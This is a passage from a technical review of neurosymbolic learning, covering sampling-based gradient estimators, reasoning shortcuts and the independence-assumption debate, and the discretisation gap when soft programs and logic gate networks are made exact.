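| Sum of two digits | 80.3 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 74.5 |

IndeCateR is a less noisy variant of REINFORCE that takes a sample and tries every possible value of one concept at a time. ISED did best on four of these five tasks. It beat an ordinary neural network by just under 4 points on leaves and by 31 on rooms, but those two test sets had only about 100 pictures each.

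Solko-Breslin and colleagues also varied the number of program calls on longer sums. IndeCateR+ is a version of IndeCateR adapted to many inputs.

| Digits added | Calls per example | ISED | IndeCateR | IndeCateR+ | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80 | 87.3 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 800 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 88.6 | 8.3 |
| 12 | 120 | 85.7 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 1,200 | 86.7 | 77.9 | 86.9 | 8.2 |
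| 16 | 160 | 6.5 | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| 16 | 1,600 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 83.5 | 6.3 |

ISED needs about a tenth as many calls as competing methods for sums of 8 or 12 digits, which matters if each call costs money. With 16 digits it fails even with 1,600 calls. Random guesses for 16 digits add up to a typical sum about 3% of the time, so 1,600 calls produce dozens of right answers to learn from. ISED probably fails because, as with the sum of 256 digits, each right answer contains so little information about any one digit.

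In *CTSketch*, Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2025) avoid repeated sampling by running the program on its possible inputs before training and storing the results in a table. During training, they use a compressed version of the table to calculate the expected answer from the network's probabilities. They use the exact program for testing. A single table for adding 1,024 digits would be impossibly large, so they split the sum into ten rounds of adding pairs, with one table per round. These tables compress well because every entry is the sum of two numbers.

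With 256 digits, CTSketch got 7.8% of the sums right, while IndeCateR got 0.5% with up to 25,600 calls per example. With 1,024 digits, CTSketch got 2.7% right and A-NeSI 1.2%. The gap was much larger on single digits, where CTSketch was 93.7% accurate and A-NeSI only 17.9%. CTSketch's main limitation is that a person has to split up any large program by hand, which is impossible if nobody can inspect how the program works.

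DPNL, by Valentin and colleagues, gets exact probabilities from ordinary code by running it on incomplete inputs. It starts with every concept blank. When the program reads a blank, DPNL tries each possible value in turn. If the program finishes without reading the remaining blanks, that one run gives the result for every way of filling them. For example, a program might check 1720 + 2196 = 3916 by adding from the right and stopping at the first wrong digit. If DPNL tries 0 and 5 as the last digits of the two numbers being added, the program stops at once, which rules out all one million combinations of the other six digits.

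DPNL can also stop early and still give guaranteed bounds on a probability. If the settled cases give the right answer with a total probability of 0.30 and a wrong one with 0.60, the exact probability of the right answer is between 0.30 and 0.40. In tests with random digit probabilities, DPNL handled numbers with seven or more digits, on which ProbLog ran out of time. DPNL must still explore exponentially many cases if the program reads nearly every input before finishing.

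### Branches that depend on the network

Sampling can also recover a derivative that an if-else statement blocks. In *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, Yang and Chaudhuri (2022) train networks inside control programs so that the whole program stays safe. In their small example, the network outputs a number between −2 and 2. Outputs up to 1 lead to an unsafe branch, and higher outputs lead to a safe one. The unsafe outputs cover three quarters of the range, so the method samples the unsafe branch with probability 0.75.

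This probability changes smoothly as the network's range shifts, so an extended form of REINFORCE can make the unsafe branch less likely while ordinary gradients make it less dangerous. Sampling can miss a rare unsafe branch, so a low measured loss does not prove that the program is safe. By contrast, the runtime in *Differentiate the Evaluator, Not the Program* (Sheneman, 2026) gives exact gradients for the numbers along the path a program takes, but none for the choice of path.

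### How close the gradients are

Maene and colleagues also compared the gradients from several of these methods with exact gradients. The table gives the average cosine similarity on 120 formulas from the 2021 model-counting competition and on 100 cases of the traffic rules.

| Method | Samples | Competition formulas | Traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME | 100 | 0.784 | 0.955 |
| Product t-norm | none | 0.643 | 0.918 |
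| Gumbel-softmax | 10 | 0.584 | 0.897 |
| Straight-through | 10 | 0.195 | 0.537 |
| Gödel t-norm (minimum and maximum) | none | 0.092 | 0.191 |
| REINFORCE | 10,000 | 0.035 | 0.006 |

WeightME does well because it samples only worlds in which the formula is true, but finding such worlds requires a solver and can take exponential time. REINFORCE samples from all worlds and usually draws none in which the formula is true. Gumbel-softmax and straight-through do better than REINFORCE with far fewer samples because Maene and colleagues evaluated the formula in fuzzy logic for these two methods, so even a sample that made the formula false gave a gradient. Their results therefore do not test a fully exact program. The comparison does not include I-MLE.

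Comparing single gradients puts REINFORCE at a disadvantage, because its errors would cancel over many training steps. But none of the fast methods was reliable in the full optimisations from the previous section either.

The formulas in those optimisations had up to 1,000 variables, whereas a question about red cubes in a scene with ten objects involves only 20 facts. If an untrained network gives each fact a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer is "two", an exact executor returns it in about 28% of samples. REINFORCE would therefore have successes to learn from, but its estimates would be noisy. Knowing that the answer is "two" lowers each object's chance of being a red cube from 0.25 to 0.20, while an estimate of that chance from 100 runs is typically off by about 0.08. Averaging over many questions would reduce this error, but a soft executor has no sampling noise.

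## When right answers come from wrong concepts

The training methods described so far, soft or exact, search for concepts that make the program's answers right. If several sets of concepts do this equally well, they have the same loss, so the loss does not favor the intended set. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gives the right answers using concepts with unintended meanings.

### Wrong digits with the right sums

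*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to the subject, gives an example with handwritten digits. The training data consist of two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network receives the pictures and the totals, and processes each picture separately.

| Picture shows | Intended reading | A shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
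| 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |

With the shortcut, the first sum becomes 3 + 6 = 9 and the second 1 + 4 = 5, so both totals are right even though all four digits being added are misread. Many other shortcuts also fit the data. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, and the two sums have no digit in common, so there are 60 possible readings, only one of which is intended. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 to the training data forces the correct reading of the 5, and therefore of the 4, which leaves six readings. Adding 5 + 3 = 8 as well leaves only the intended one.

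A shortcut does no harm while the system only adds the same kinds of pairs, but it can cause errors when someone reuses the concepts for another task. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian will always stop correctly, and more training data won't expose the mistake, even if they include every combination of lights and pedestrians. But if an ambulance used the same network with rules that allow it to pass red lights in an emergency, it would drive on during emergencies even when people were in the road.

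### When "red" means "red cube"

The same thing can happen with questions about pictures. Suppose every red object in the training pictures is a cube, and the question is always "How many red things are there?" A network that takes "red" to mean "red cube" gets every count right. If every cube is also red, the network could take "red" to mean "cube" and still count correctly. The concept learner made a similar mistake on CLEVR-CoGenT, where it told shapes apart by their colours.

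In the ordinary CLEVR pictures, colour and shape vary independently, so counting questions can determine what "red" means. Each of the 96 kinds of object has an unknown that is 1 if the network classifies that kind as red and 0 if it doesn't. The unknowns for the objects in a picture must add up to the right count, so each picture gives one equation. Two pictures that differ by one added object determine the unknown for that object, and 96 sufficiently different pictures determine all the unknowns.

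This argument assumes that the network classifies an object the same way wherever it appears. A network that uses the whole picture could count the red objects and then label any set of that many objects as red. The concept learner does use features of the whole picture, so the counts alone don't rule this out. It still classified about 99% of properties correctly, presumably because a consistent rule for "red" is much easier to learn, and because CLEVR also includes other kinds of questions.

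### How to count the shortcuts

It is possible to count shortcuts before training anything. Write $g$ for the true concepts in a picture, $\beta$ for the program that turns concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ for a remapping, which replaces each combination of true concepts with the combination the network reports. Marconato and colleagues count the remappings that leave every training answer unchanged, and subtract one for the intended reading:

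$$\text{shortcuts} = \sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\big] - 1$$

For example, take two pictures that each show a 0 or a 1, and a program that answers whether the digits differ. There are four possible pairs, so there are 4⁴ = 256 remappings. A remapping keeps the answers right if it sends each pair to one of the two pairs with the same answer, and 2⁴ = 16 remappings do so. One of these leaves every pair unchanged, and the other 15 are shortcuts. If the same network reads each picture separately, there are only four remappings, and the only shortcut is to swap 0 and 1.

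If the training data cover every combination of concepts and $M$ of those combinations share an answer, that answer multiplies the number of remappings by $M^M$. With ten objects, there are 45 ways for exactly two to be red, so the answer "two" alone contributes a factor of about 10⁷⁴ for a network that looks at the whole scene. This is why it matters so much whether a network has to judge each object separately. For tasks too large to count by hand, a tool called countrss estimates the number of remappings by turning the task into model counting, the same problem that makes exact probabilities hard to compute.

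If the count is zero, then under some assumptions a network that always gets the answers right must also have the right concepts. The picture has to show the concepts unambiguously, and the concepts have to determine the answer. The executor also must not be able to produce a definite answer by mixing descriptions whose answers differ. An executor that computes exact probabilities meets this last condition, but one that uses a soft count, which adds up the probabilities, does not. Suppose every training picture shows one red and one green block, and the right count of red things is 1. An exact executor allows two readings, since "red" could mean red or green. A soft count allows a third, in which each block is red with probability 0.5, because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the squared loss is zero. An exact executor would give exactly one red block a probability of only 0.5.

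Marconato and colleagues also describe a simpler test for systems that read each of $k$ objects with the same network. A task passes if scenes in which all the objects have the same value give a different answer for each value. Addition passes, because 3 + 3 and 4 + 4 have different totals. The question "Do the digits differ?" fails, because two 0s and two 1s both give "no". If a task passes, a low error on answers guarantees a low error on concepts, but the bound is proportional to the $k$-th root of the answer error, so the guarantee gets weaker as the number of objects grows.

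### Which questions fix a concept

An answer that names a concept works almost like a label. Other answers leave more open:

| Question | Answer | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| What colour is the sphere? | red | The sphere's colour, if the network can find the sphere |
| Is there a red thing? | no | No object is red |
| Is there a red thing? | yes | At least one object is red, but not which |
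| How many red things are there? | 3 | The total, but not which objects |
| Are the two blocks the same colour? | yes | Nothing about which colour is which |

A network that had swapped red and green throughout would answer every question of the last kind correctly. Questions answered "yes" become more useful once the network has learned from those answered "no". If it already knows that all but one of the objects in a picture are not red, a "yes" means that the remaining object is red.

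Whether a model can reach the right answer from wrong concepts depends on how many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer. For example, a single object may be red, a cube, both or neither. If a question has a different answer for each of these four cases, wrong concepts can't produce the right answer. But "Is it red or a cube?" has the same answer in three of them, so a model can confuse those three and still answer correctly.

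CLEVR's answers name colours, shapes, sizes and materials, but never spatial relations such as "left", which the concept learner learned less well.

### Why separate probabilities cannot express doubt

When the training data fit two readings, a system's probabilities should at least reflect uncertainty about which is right. In most systems in this field they can't, because the networks make the independence assumption, meaning that they output a separate probability for each concept and treat the concepts as independent given the picture.

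Suppose the pictures show a 1 and a 0, and the answer is that the digits differ. Without labels, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally good readings, so each should get a probability of 0.5. Each digit taken alone is then a 1 with probability 0.5, but a network that outputs only these two numbers ends up somewhere else:

| Reading | Doubt between the two readings | Separate probabilities of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
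| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 |
| *Chance that the digits differ* | 1 | 0.5 |

If the answer is that the digits are the same, the system would have to express "both are 1 or neither is", which separate probabilities can't do either.

Training then forces the network to choose. If the probabilities of a 1 are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that the digits differ is

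$$p_1(1-p_2) + (1-p_1)p_2$$

This is 1 only if one of the probabilities is 1 and the other is 0. Its derivative with respect to $p_1$ is $1 - 2p_2$, so if $p_2$ starts slightly below 0.5, training raises $p_1$, which then makes training lower $p_2$. A small chance difference in the starting parameters therefore grows until $p_1$ is 1 and $p_2$ is 0.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues ran this task 20 times in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025). The network learned to answer correctly in every run, but in 11 of them it swapped the 0s and 1s and was highly confident in the swapped digits.

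They also prove that independent probabilities can express this kind of doubt only in the rare case where, for each scene, the possible readings agree on some of the concepts and allow every combination of the others. This condition would hold if the question were only about the first digit, since the second could then be anything. It fails for (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the value of one digit determines the other.

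### The dispute over independence

In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025) dispute that independence is to blame. They accept that systems tend to settle on one of several valid solutions, but attribute this to applying neurosymbolic methods improperly. In their experiment, the program answers whether at least one of two digits is a 0. A network that gave each digit its own probabilities learned the digits well. A more expressive network, which gave a probability to each of the four possible pairs, learned to answer correctly but got many of the digits wrong.

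Van Krieken and colleagues reply that this task has no shortcuts. The answer "no" means that both digits are 1, so the network can learn from those pairs what a 1 looks like. It can then learn what a 0 looks like from pairs that contain one of each. Because the answers leave no uncertainty about the digits, the task can't show whether a network can represent uncertainty.

They tested several networks on both tasks, including a joint network with four outputs and one that predicts the digits in sequence, so that the second prediction can depend on the first. They also tried a loss that rewards equal probabilities for all the readings that fit the answer. The calibration error is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. All the networks in the table answered more than 99.7% of the questions correctly.

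| Network and loss | Digits right, no shortcuts (%) | Calibration error (%) | Digits right, with a shortcut (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, ordinary loss | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint, ordinary loss | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint, equalising loss | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| In sequence, ordinary loss | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| In sequence, equalising loss | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

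On the task with a shortcut, no network can be expected to get more than about half the digits right on average, so calibration error is the more useful measure. The sequential network with the ordinary loss was exactly as overconfident as the one with separate probabilities, so dropping the independence assumption is not enough. But only networks without that assumption combined right answers with a low calibration error. With separate probabilities, the equalising loss reduced the accuracy of the answers to about chance.

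On the task without shortcuts, the equalising loss lowered the sequential network's accuracy on digits from 99.9% to 88.8%. It therefore helps to know whether a task has shortcuts before choosing a loss.

Marra and colleagues treat independence as a choice made in a particular model, since DeepProbLog's rules can make concepts depend on a shared cause. In the digit task, a programmer could add a random fact that decides whether the network's 0s and 1s are swapped. Van Krieken and colleagues agree that this would work, but point out that benchmarks come with fixed programs and hardly anyone adds such facts. So the two groups largely agree on what these languages can express. The results about shortcuts apply to systems that assume independence, as most do in practice.

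Two methods avoid the assumption without a new program. The first trains several ordinary networks to find different solutions and averages their outputs. The networks agree where the training data determine a concept. Elsewhere they differ, so the average is uncertain. Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten networks are enough.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) presents the other method. The model starts with every concept hidden and reveals them over several steps. Each step treats the hidden concepts as independent, so the usual fast methods still work, but later steps can take account of what earlier ones revealed. In the digit task, the model could reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then make the second digit the other one. The paper reports better accuracy than earlier systems of this type on tasks that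 include route planning and driving, along with good calibration.

Neither method determines which reading is right, but a system that is uncertain about the right concepts can show its users where a few labels would help most.

### Labels, prototypes and extra tasks

Labelling some of the concepts is the most direct remedy, and Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, show that the way a system uses the labels can matter more than their number. They label one picture of each concept and use it as a prototype. The network turns every picture into a vector, and the prototype of a digit is the average vector of its labelled examples. The closer a new picture is to a prototype, the more probable that digit becomes:

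$$\Pr[\text{digit } c] = \frac{\exp(-\lVert z - c_c \rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(-\lVert z - c_{c'} \rVert^2)}$$

Here $z$ is the picture's vector and $c_c$ is the prototype for digit $c$. The concept learner's embedding of "red" plays a similar role. But training can move that embedding anywhere that gives the right answers, while a prototype stays tied to its examples.

The main test was digit addition with only some pairs of digits, which allows many shortcuts. The table shows the F1 score for digits, which ranges from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and false identifications.

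| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Network must also reconstruct the picture | 7 | 1 | 5 |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| The same labels, plus a reward for using all digits | 96 | 31 | 98 |
| Pretraining on one picture per digit and altered copies | 55 | 42 | 39 |
| Prototypes from one picture per digit | 96 | 98 | 95 |

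Reconstruction is meant to stop a network from merging two digits, since a shared symbol wouldn't specify which one to draw. Reconstruction can't prevent a swap, because a network can draw a 2 from the symbol "4" as easily as from the symbol "2". But a swap is easier to repair afterwards, because someone can look at a few examples and rename the concepts, which wouldn't separate merged digits.

Prototypes made less difference elsewhere. On a task about patterns of coloured shapes, they raised DeepProbLog's score from 25 to 94, but pretraining on the labelled examples had already reached 91. The score fell to 65 when one concept had no labelled example and to 42 when two had none. On real driving scenes, with 126 labelled pictures, prototypes raised the score only from 8 to 16, and results varied between runs by about as much as that gain. The method needs pictures of the same concept to form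 a cluster, and pictures of a handwritten 3 do so much more easily than pictures that share a reason to stop a car.

Another remedy is to train the same concepts on several tasks, since a shortcut then has to work for all of them. The next table shows how many readings fit the two earlier examples, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, when the answers include more than the sum.

| What the training answers give | Readings that fit |
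|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is greater | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and product together leave only the intended reading. This is a mistake, because swapping 4 with 5, or 2 with 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. The comparison rules out these swaps, although on its own it is much weaker than the product.

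### Whether soft truth values invite shortcuts

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* argues that soft logic contributes to reasoning shortcuts because it lets a system satisfy a rule with partial truth values without ever committing to a definite classification. Its method writes the rules as a matrix in which each entry stands for one definite statement, such as "these two pictures show a 2 and a 3", so that an error can be traced directly to the output that caused it.

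In one test, the networks got no labels for the digit 6. They had only the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by never classifying a rotated picture as a 9. With the semantic loss, the network did this every time and recognised none of the 6s. With the matrix method, it recognised 92.3% of them.

But a network can evade this rule without partial truth. It could call every rotated 6 an 8 with complete certainty, and an exact executor would detect no error. The matrix method isn't exact either, because it computes "and" with the Łukasiewicz t-norm. DeepStochLog, which works with probabilities, did even better, at 97.7%, while NeurASP, which also has explicit statements and uses an exact solver, recognised no 6s. The paper concludes that explicit statements are not enough.

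There is also a general reason to doubt the argument. When every concept is definitely true or false, soft and exact executors that follow the same logic give the same answers. Marconato and colleagues point out that they therefore share all the shortcuts that use only definite values, including the swapped digits and the confusion of pedestrians with red lights. Soft values can add other shortcuts, like the blocks that are all half red, but an exact executor would remove only those.

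A second test in the paper mixes shortcuts with failures of training. The training data contained only the sums 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These determine the 0 and the 1 but not the other digits, and the matrix method scored 41.1%, almost exactly the share of 0s and 1s among the test pictures. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 determines the 2, and with it the 3 and the 4, so no shortcuts remain. NeurASP then scored 97.4%, but the matrix method reached only 68.3% and needed two more sums to reach 99.5%. DeepProbLog stayed at 0.2% throughout, although even a network with a shortcut would have recognised the 0s and 1s. The low scores after 0 + 2 was added must come from training that failed to find the only solution.

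## Turning a soft program back into an exact one

Even with the right concepts, a soft executor can give wrong answers, because small uncertainties compound over a long program. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if twenty conditions all hold, and each has a score of 0.95. An exact executor thresholds the scores, finds twenty true conditions and answers "yes". A soft executor that multiplies the scores gets 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 and answers "no". The product drops below 0.5 at the fourteenth condition. A soft executor that takes the minimum instead gets 0.95 however many conditions there are.

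Small scores can also add up in a count, as in the earlier example, where ten objects that each scored 0.1 for red counted as one red object.

Whether these answers are mistakes depends on how closely the scores match the network's actual accuracy. If the conditions are independent and a score of 0.95 is right 95% of the time, all twenty conditions hold together only 36% of the time, and the exact executor's "yes" is usually wrong. But a network can classify nearly every object correctly while giving scores of only 0.95. In that case the exact executor is right, and the soft one is wrong because the scores are too low.

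Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give a general limit on how errors build up over a chain of steps:

$$\text{total error} \le \sum_k \varepsilon_k \prod_{j>k} L_j$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the error that step $k$ adds, which is zero if the step computes its result exactly, and $L_j$ is the largest factor by which step $j$ can multiply an error it receives. Multiplying by a score can't magnify an error, because the score is at most 1, so after twenty such steps that each add an error of 0.0001, the result is off by at most 0.002. If every step could multiply earlier errors by 1.5, the limit would be about 0.66.

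The usual remedy is to train the soft program and then run an exact one. For the concept learner of Mao and colleagues, this only requires thresholding the scores and swapping in exact operations, because the program is already definite. Other systems also soften the program by running a weighted mixture of many possible programs during training, so they have to pick one afterwards.

### Learning rules by gradient descent

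Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, made this search differentiable. In one of their tasks, the system has to learn what "even" means. It knows which number is zero and which number follows which, and it has the numbers from 0 to 10 with labels for even and odd. It works as follows:

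1. It lists every rule that fits a template. Each rule has two conditions and mentions no particular number. The rules may use a helper relation, which the system also has to define.
2. It gives a weight to each pair of rules that could define "even" or the helper relation. A softmax turns the weights into probabilities.
3. It gives the known facts a value of 1 and all other statements 0, then applies every pair of rules. A rule's conclusion gets the product of the values of its two conditions.
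4. It averages the conclusions using the probabilities of the pairs. It combines each average $b$ with the statement's previous value $a$ by the product "or", $a + b - ab$, and repeats steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
5. It compares the final value of a statement such as "4 is even" with its label, and backpropagates the error to the weights.
6. After 6,000 rounds of training, it keeps the rules with a probability above 0.1 and discards the rest.

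With more readable names, one solution it found is:

```
even(X)    :- zero(X)
even(X)    :- even(Y), plus2(Y,X)
plus2(X,Y) :- succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

Zero is even, and so is any number that is two more than an even number. The system invented `plus2` itself.

Discarding the other rules matters because the formula in step 4 treats each repetition as new evidence. Suppose a wrong rule keeps a probability of 0.05 and its conditions are known facts. Its false conclusion has a value of 0.05 after one repetition but 0.64 after twenty. Larger numbers need more repetitions, so a soft program that works on small numbers could fail on large ones.

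On data without errors, the probabilities settled completely on one solution unless training got stuck, so nothing was lost by discarding the rest. Training often got stuck on the harder tasks. In 200 runs per task, the system succeeded every time on 11 of 20 tasks, but only 48.5% of the time on this version of "even" and 10% of the time on multiples of three. Evans and Grefenstette measured these success rates with the soft weights still in place. For multiples of three, they trained on the numbers 0 to 6 and tested on 7, 8 and 9. Their claim that the rules work for numbers of any size is based on reading the rules, which is a good reason to extract them.

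When some labels are wrong, the probabilities tend to spread over several rules, and discarding the less likely ones can change the answers. *ANDRE* (2026) learns rules by softly choosing whether to include, negate or leave out each condition, and adds training losses that push these choices towards definite values.

### Logic gates and the discretisation gap

A differentiable logic gate network applies the same idea to circuits. Each gate takes two inputs and has to become one of the 16 functions of two bits, such as "and" or "or". During training, it computes soft versions of all 16 and averages them, weighted by probabilities from a softmax. After training, it keeps only the most probable function. The finished network runs very fast, because computer hardware consists of such gates.

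Suppose a gate gives "and" a probability of 0.6, "or" 0.3 and "exclusive or" 0.1. For the inputs 1 and 0, the three functions return 0, 1 and 1, so the soft gate outputs their weighted average, 0.4. Once the gate keeps only "and", its most probable function, it outputs 0, but later gates learned to work with 0.4.

The discretisation gap is the accuracy a network loses when it is switched from soft to exact. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using networks of about three million gates. Accuracy fell by about 3%. The gap was larger in deeper networks and small on easier pictures such as handwritten digits. After training, 49.81% of the gates were still about as undecided as untrained ones.

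To reduce the gap, Yousefi and colleagues added Gumbel noise to the gates' weights and ran only the function with the highest noisy weight at each gate. For the backward pass they used the gradient of the soft mixture, a form of straight-through training. This cut the gap by 98%, left no undecided gates, and reached the same accuracy 4.5 times as fast. The noise alone reduced the gap, and running a single function reduced it further but slowed learning slightly. They show that the noise favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, so rounding the weights does less damage.

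The softmax temperature affects both training speed and accuracy. At 0.25 the network took 440,000 iterations to get close to its best accuracy of 57.3%. At 1.0 it took 918,000 and reached 57.8%, and at 2.0 it reached only 49.0%. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) uses two temperatures, a low one for choosing each gate's function and a high one for the gradient, so that the functions not chosen still receive corrections.

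*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) describes work by Kim that separates two gaps between a soft program and its exact version. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture of functions with one function, and the computation gap comes from running that function on bits instead of fractions. *Predicate Neuron* (Konstantoulas, Loi and Sgarbas, 2026) removes only the selection gap. Its unit uses a single number to choose between "and", "or" and "exclusive or", and can commit to one of them during training, but its inputs may still be fractions. The paper recommends the soft mixture early in training and the definite choice later, when stable outputs help the rest of the network learn.

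### Confident gates can still round badly

A network can have a small discretisation gap and still be far from the best exact network. It can also perform much worse after rounding, even when every gate has nearly all its probability on one function. Gerlach proves this with a construction like the following. Suppose 100 gates feed into a sum that should be 1, and each gate is 99% likely to be the function that always outputs 0 and 1% likely to be the one that always outputs 1. The soft sum is exactly 1. Rounding every gate to its likelier function gives a sum of 0, while the best exact network has one gate that outputs 1.

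Making gates exact before training ends can therefore help, because the network can then adapt. Gerlach compared several schedules on CIFAR-10. The table shows the final accuracy in per cent for three networks of different size and design.

| When gates become exact | Compact-S | Compact-M | TreeLogicNet-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only after training | 64.63 | 67.67 | 59.29 |
| All at once, partway through | 66.41 | 69.26 | 60.50 |
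| One by one, once a gate's uncertainty stops changing | 64.11 | 68.47 | 59.97 |
| One by one, once the switch should lower the loss | 66.25 | 69.34 | 60.76 |

To predict whether switching a gate will lower the loss, Gerlach multiplies the change in the gate's output by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, which backpropagation has already computed. These predictions were much better than those based on the gate's uncertainty. But switching all the gates at once did about as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from training with exact gates rather than from choosing which ones to switch.

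### When one soft rule is really several

Sometimes no single exact rule matches what a soft one has learned. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five conditions. Two heavy conditions have a weight of 6 each, and three light ones have a weight of 2 each. Each condition adds its weight if it holds and subtracts it if it fails, and the soft rule is true if the total is above 12. If all five hold, the total is 18. If one light condition fails, it is 14, and if two fail, it is 10. If a heavy condition fails, it is at most 6. So the rule requires both heavy conditions and at least two of the three light ones.

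The usual method drops every weight below some threshold and treats the rest as equal. If it keeps all five conditions, the exact rule misses three of the four combinations that should make it true. If it keeps only those with large weights, the rule accepts four combinations it should reject. *Neural DNF-MT* (2025) explains that thresholding ignores how important each condition is, which the weights represent. A stricter soft rule that is false whenever any condition fails would avoid the problem, but it is harder to train.

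Baugh and colleagues instead split the soft rule into three exact ones, each with both heavy conditions and a different pair of light ones. Across ten datasets, thresholding lowered the F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.031 to 0.316. Splitting lowered it by 0.003 to 0.043 and did better on all but one dataset. The time splitting takes can grow exponentially with the number of conditions in a rule.

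### Does generalisation require exactness?

Rocha and colleagues argue that exactness decides whether a system works outside the range of its training data. They say it does so only if what it computes when in use has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A neural network that they trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 fitted the curve well in that range, but at $x = 200$ it returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000. A network that computes functions made of straight pieces can extend $|x|$ almost perfectly, because $|x|$ is such a function.

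By this standard, Logic Tensor Networks fail because neural networks still supply the truth values when the system is in use. Thresholding their outputs doesn't help, since the threshold applies to the same fitted scores. Differentiable inductive logic programming passes because it discards the soft weights and runs the extracted rules. Rocha and colleagues do not require exact values to be true or false. ProbLog's fractional probabilities also count as exact because ProbLog calculates them correctly from the probabilities it receives.

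The comparison between the two systems depends partly on their inputs. In the number tasks, the rule learner is given as certain fact which number follows which, while a Logic Tensor Network usually has to recognise things from data. Evans and Grefenstette also connected their system to a network that read handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. They expected at most 0.98² ≈ 96% accuracy on questions about two pictures, however good the rules were. Exact rules also don't prevent reasoning shortcuts. In another test, the system learned to read the digits itself, and it learned to answer whether one digit comes just before another by reading every digit $n$ as $9-n$.

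Rocha and colleagues allow for this by saying that a result is subject to the limits of every fitted component used to compute it. In the concept learner, an exact executor therefore makes `count` reliable for any number of objects, but it doesn't make recognizing "red" more reliable under unfamiliar lighting.

Soft execution can also generalise well in practice, as the concept learner did on longer programs and scenes with more objects. Rocha and colleagues would not accept this as a counterexample, because they require exact agreement even on test data chosen to make the system fail. Their argument is therefore mainly about what a system can guarantee, and less about how often a soft program will be wrong on ordinary data.

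### When to keep the uncertainty

Thresholding can discard information that a later step needs. Suppose a scene contains three cubes and the question is "What is the red cube made of?" One cube is red but blurred, and its score for "red" is 0.45. The other two score 0.02. An exact executor thresholds all three to "not red" and has no red cube to select. The soft executor's `unique` operation compares the odds, which are 0.82 for the blurred cube and 0.02 for each of the others, and picks the blurred cube with a probability of 0.95. The question implies that there is exactly one red cube, and the soft executor can use this because it still has the scores.

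Choosing the most probable value has a similar problem. If a network gives a smudged digit a probability of 0.4 of being a 5, 0.3 of being a 2 and 0.3 of being a 4, an exact program that uses the most probable digit classifies it as odd, even though the probability that it is even is 0.6.

In both examples, the problem comes from rounding the network's perceptual scores, so a system can make its rules exact and keep those scores as probabilities, as DeepProbLog does. For twenty independent conditions, each with probability 0.95, DeepProbLog would also return 0.36, so it still needs a network whose scores match how often it is correct.

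## Photographs, videos and programs written by language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from rendered blocks and handwritten digits, which a network can learn to recognise almost perfectly, but photographs are harder. Mao and colleagues' 2019 concept learner did about as well as ordinary neural networks on VQS, a set of questions about everyday photographs, without the lead it had on CLEVR. That result alone doesn't show whether the problem was in recognising things or in reasoning about them.

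### Separating seeing from reasoning

In *Neuro-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, Amizadeh, Palangi and colleagues (2020) found a way to measure visual perception and reasoning separately. They used GQA, a collection of 22 million questions about real photographs. Every question they used comes with a program, and the training and validation photographs come with scene graphs, which list the objects with their attributes and relations.

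Their executor runs first-order logic, which can state that something is true of every object or of at least one, as in "some chair is to the left of all other objects". It uses the product rules for filters, "for all" and "there exists". Checking every combination of objects would take exponential time, so the executor handles one variable at a time and passes a mask to the next step. This is fast, but it treats the entries of a mask as independent, which can give wrong probabilities, as in the earlier examples.

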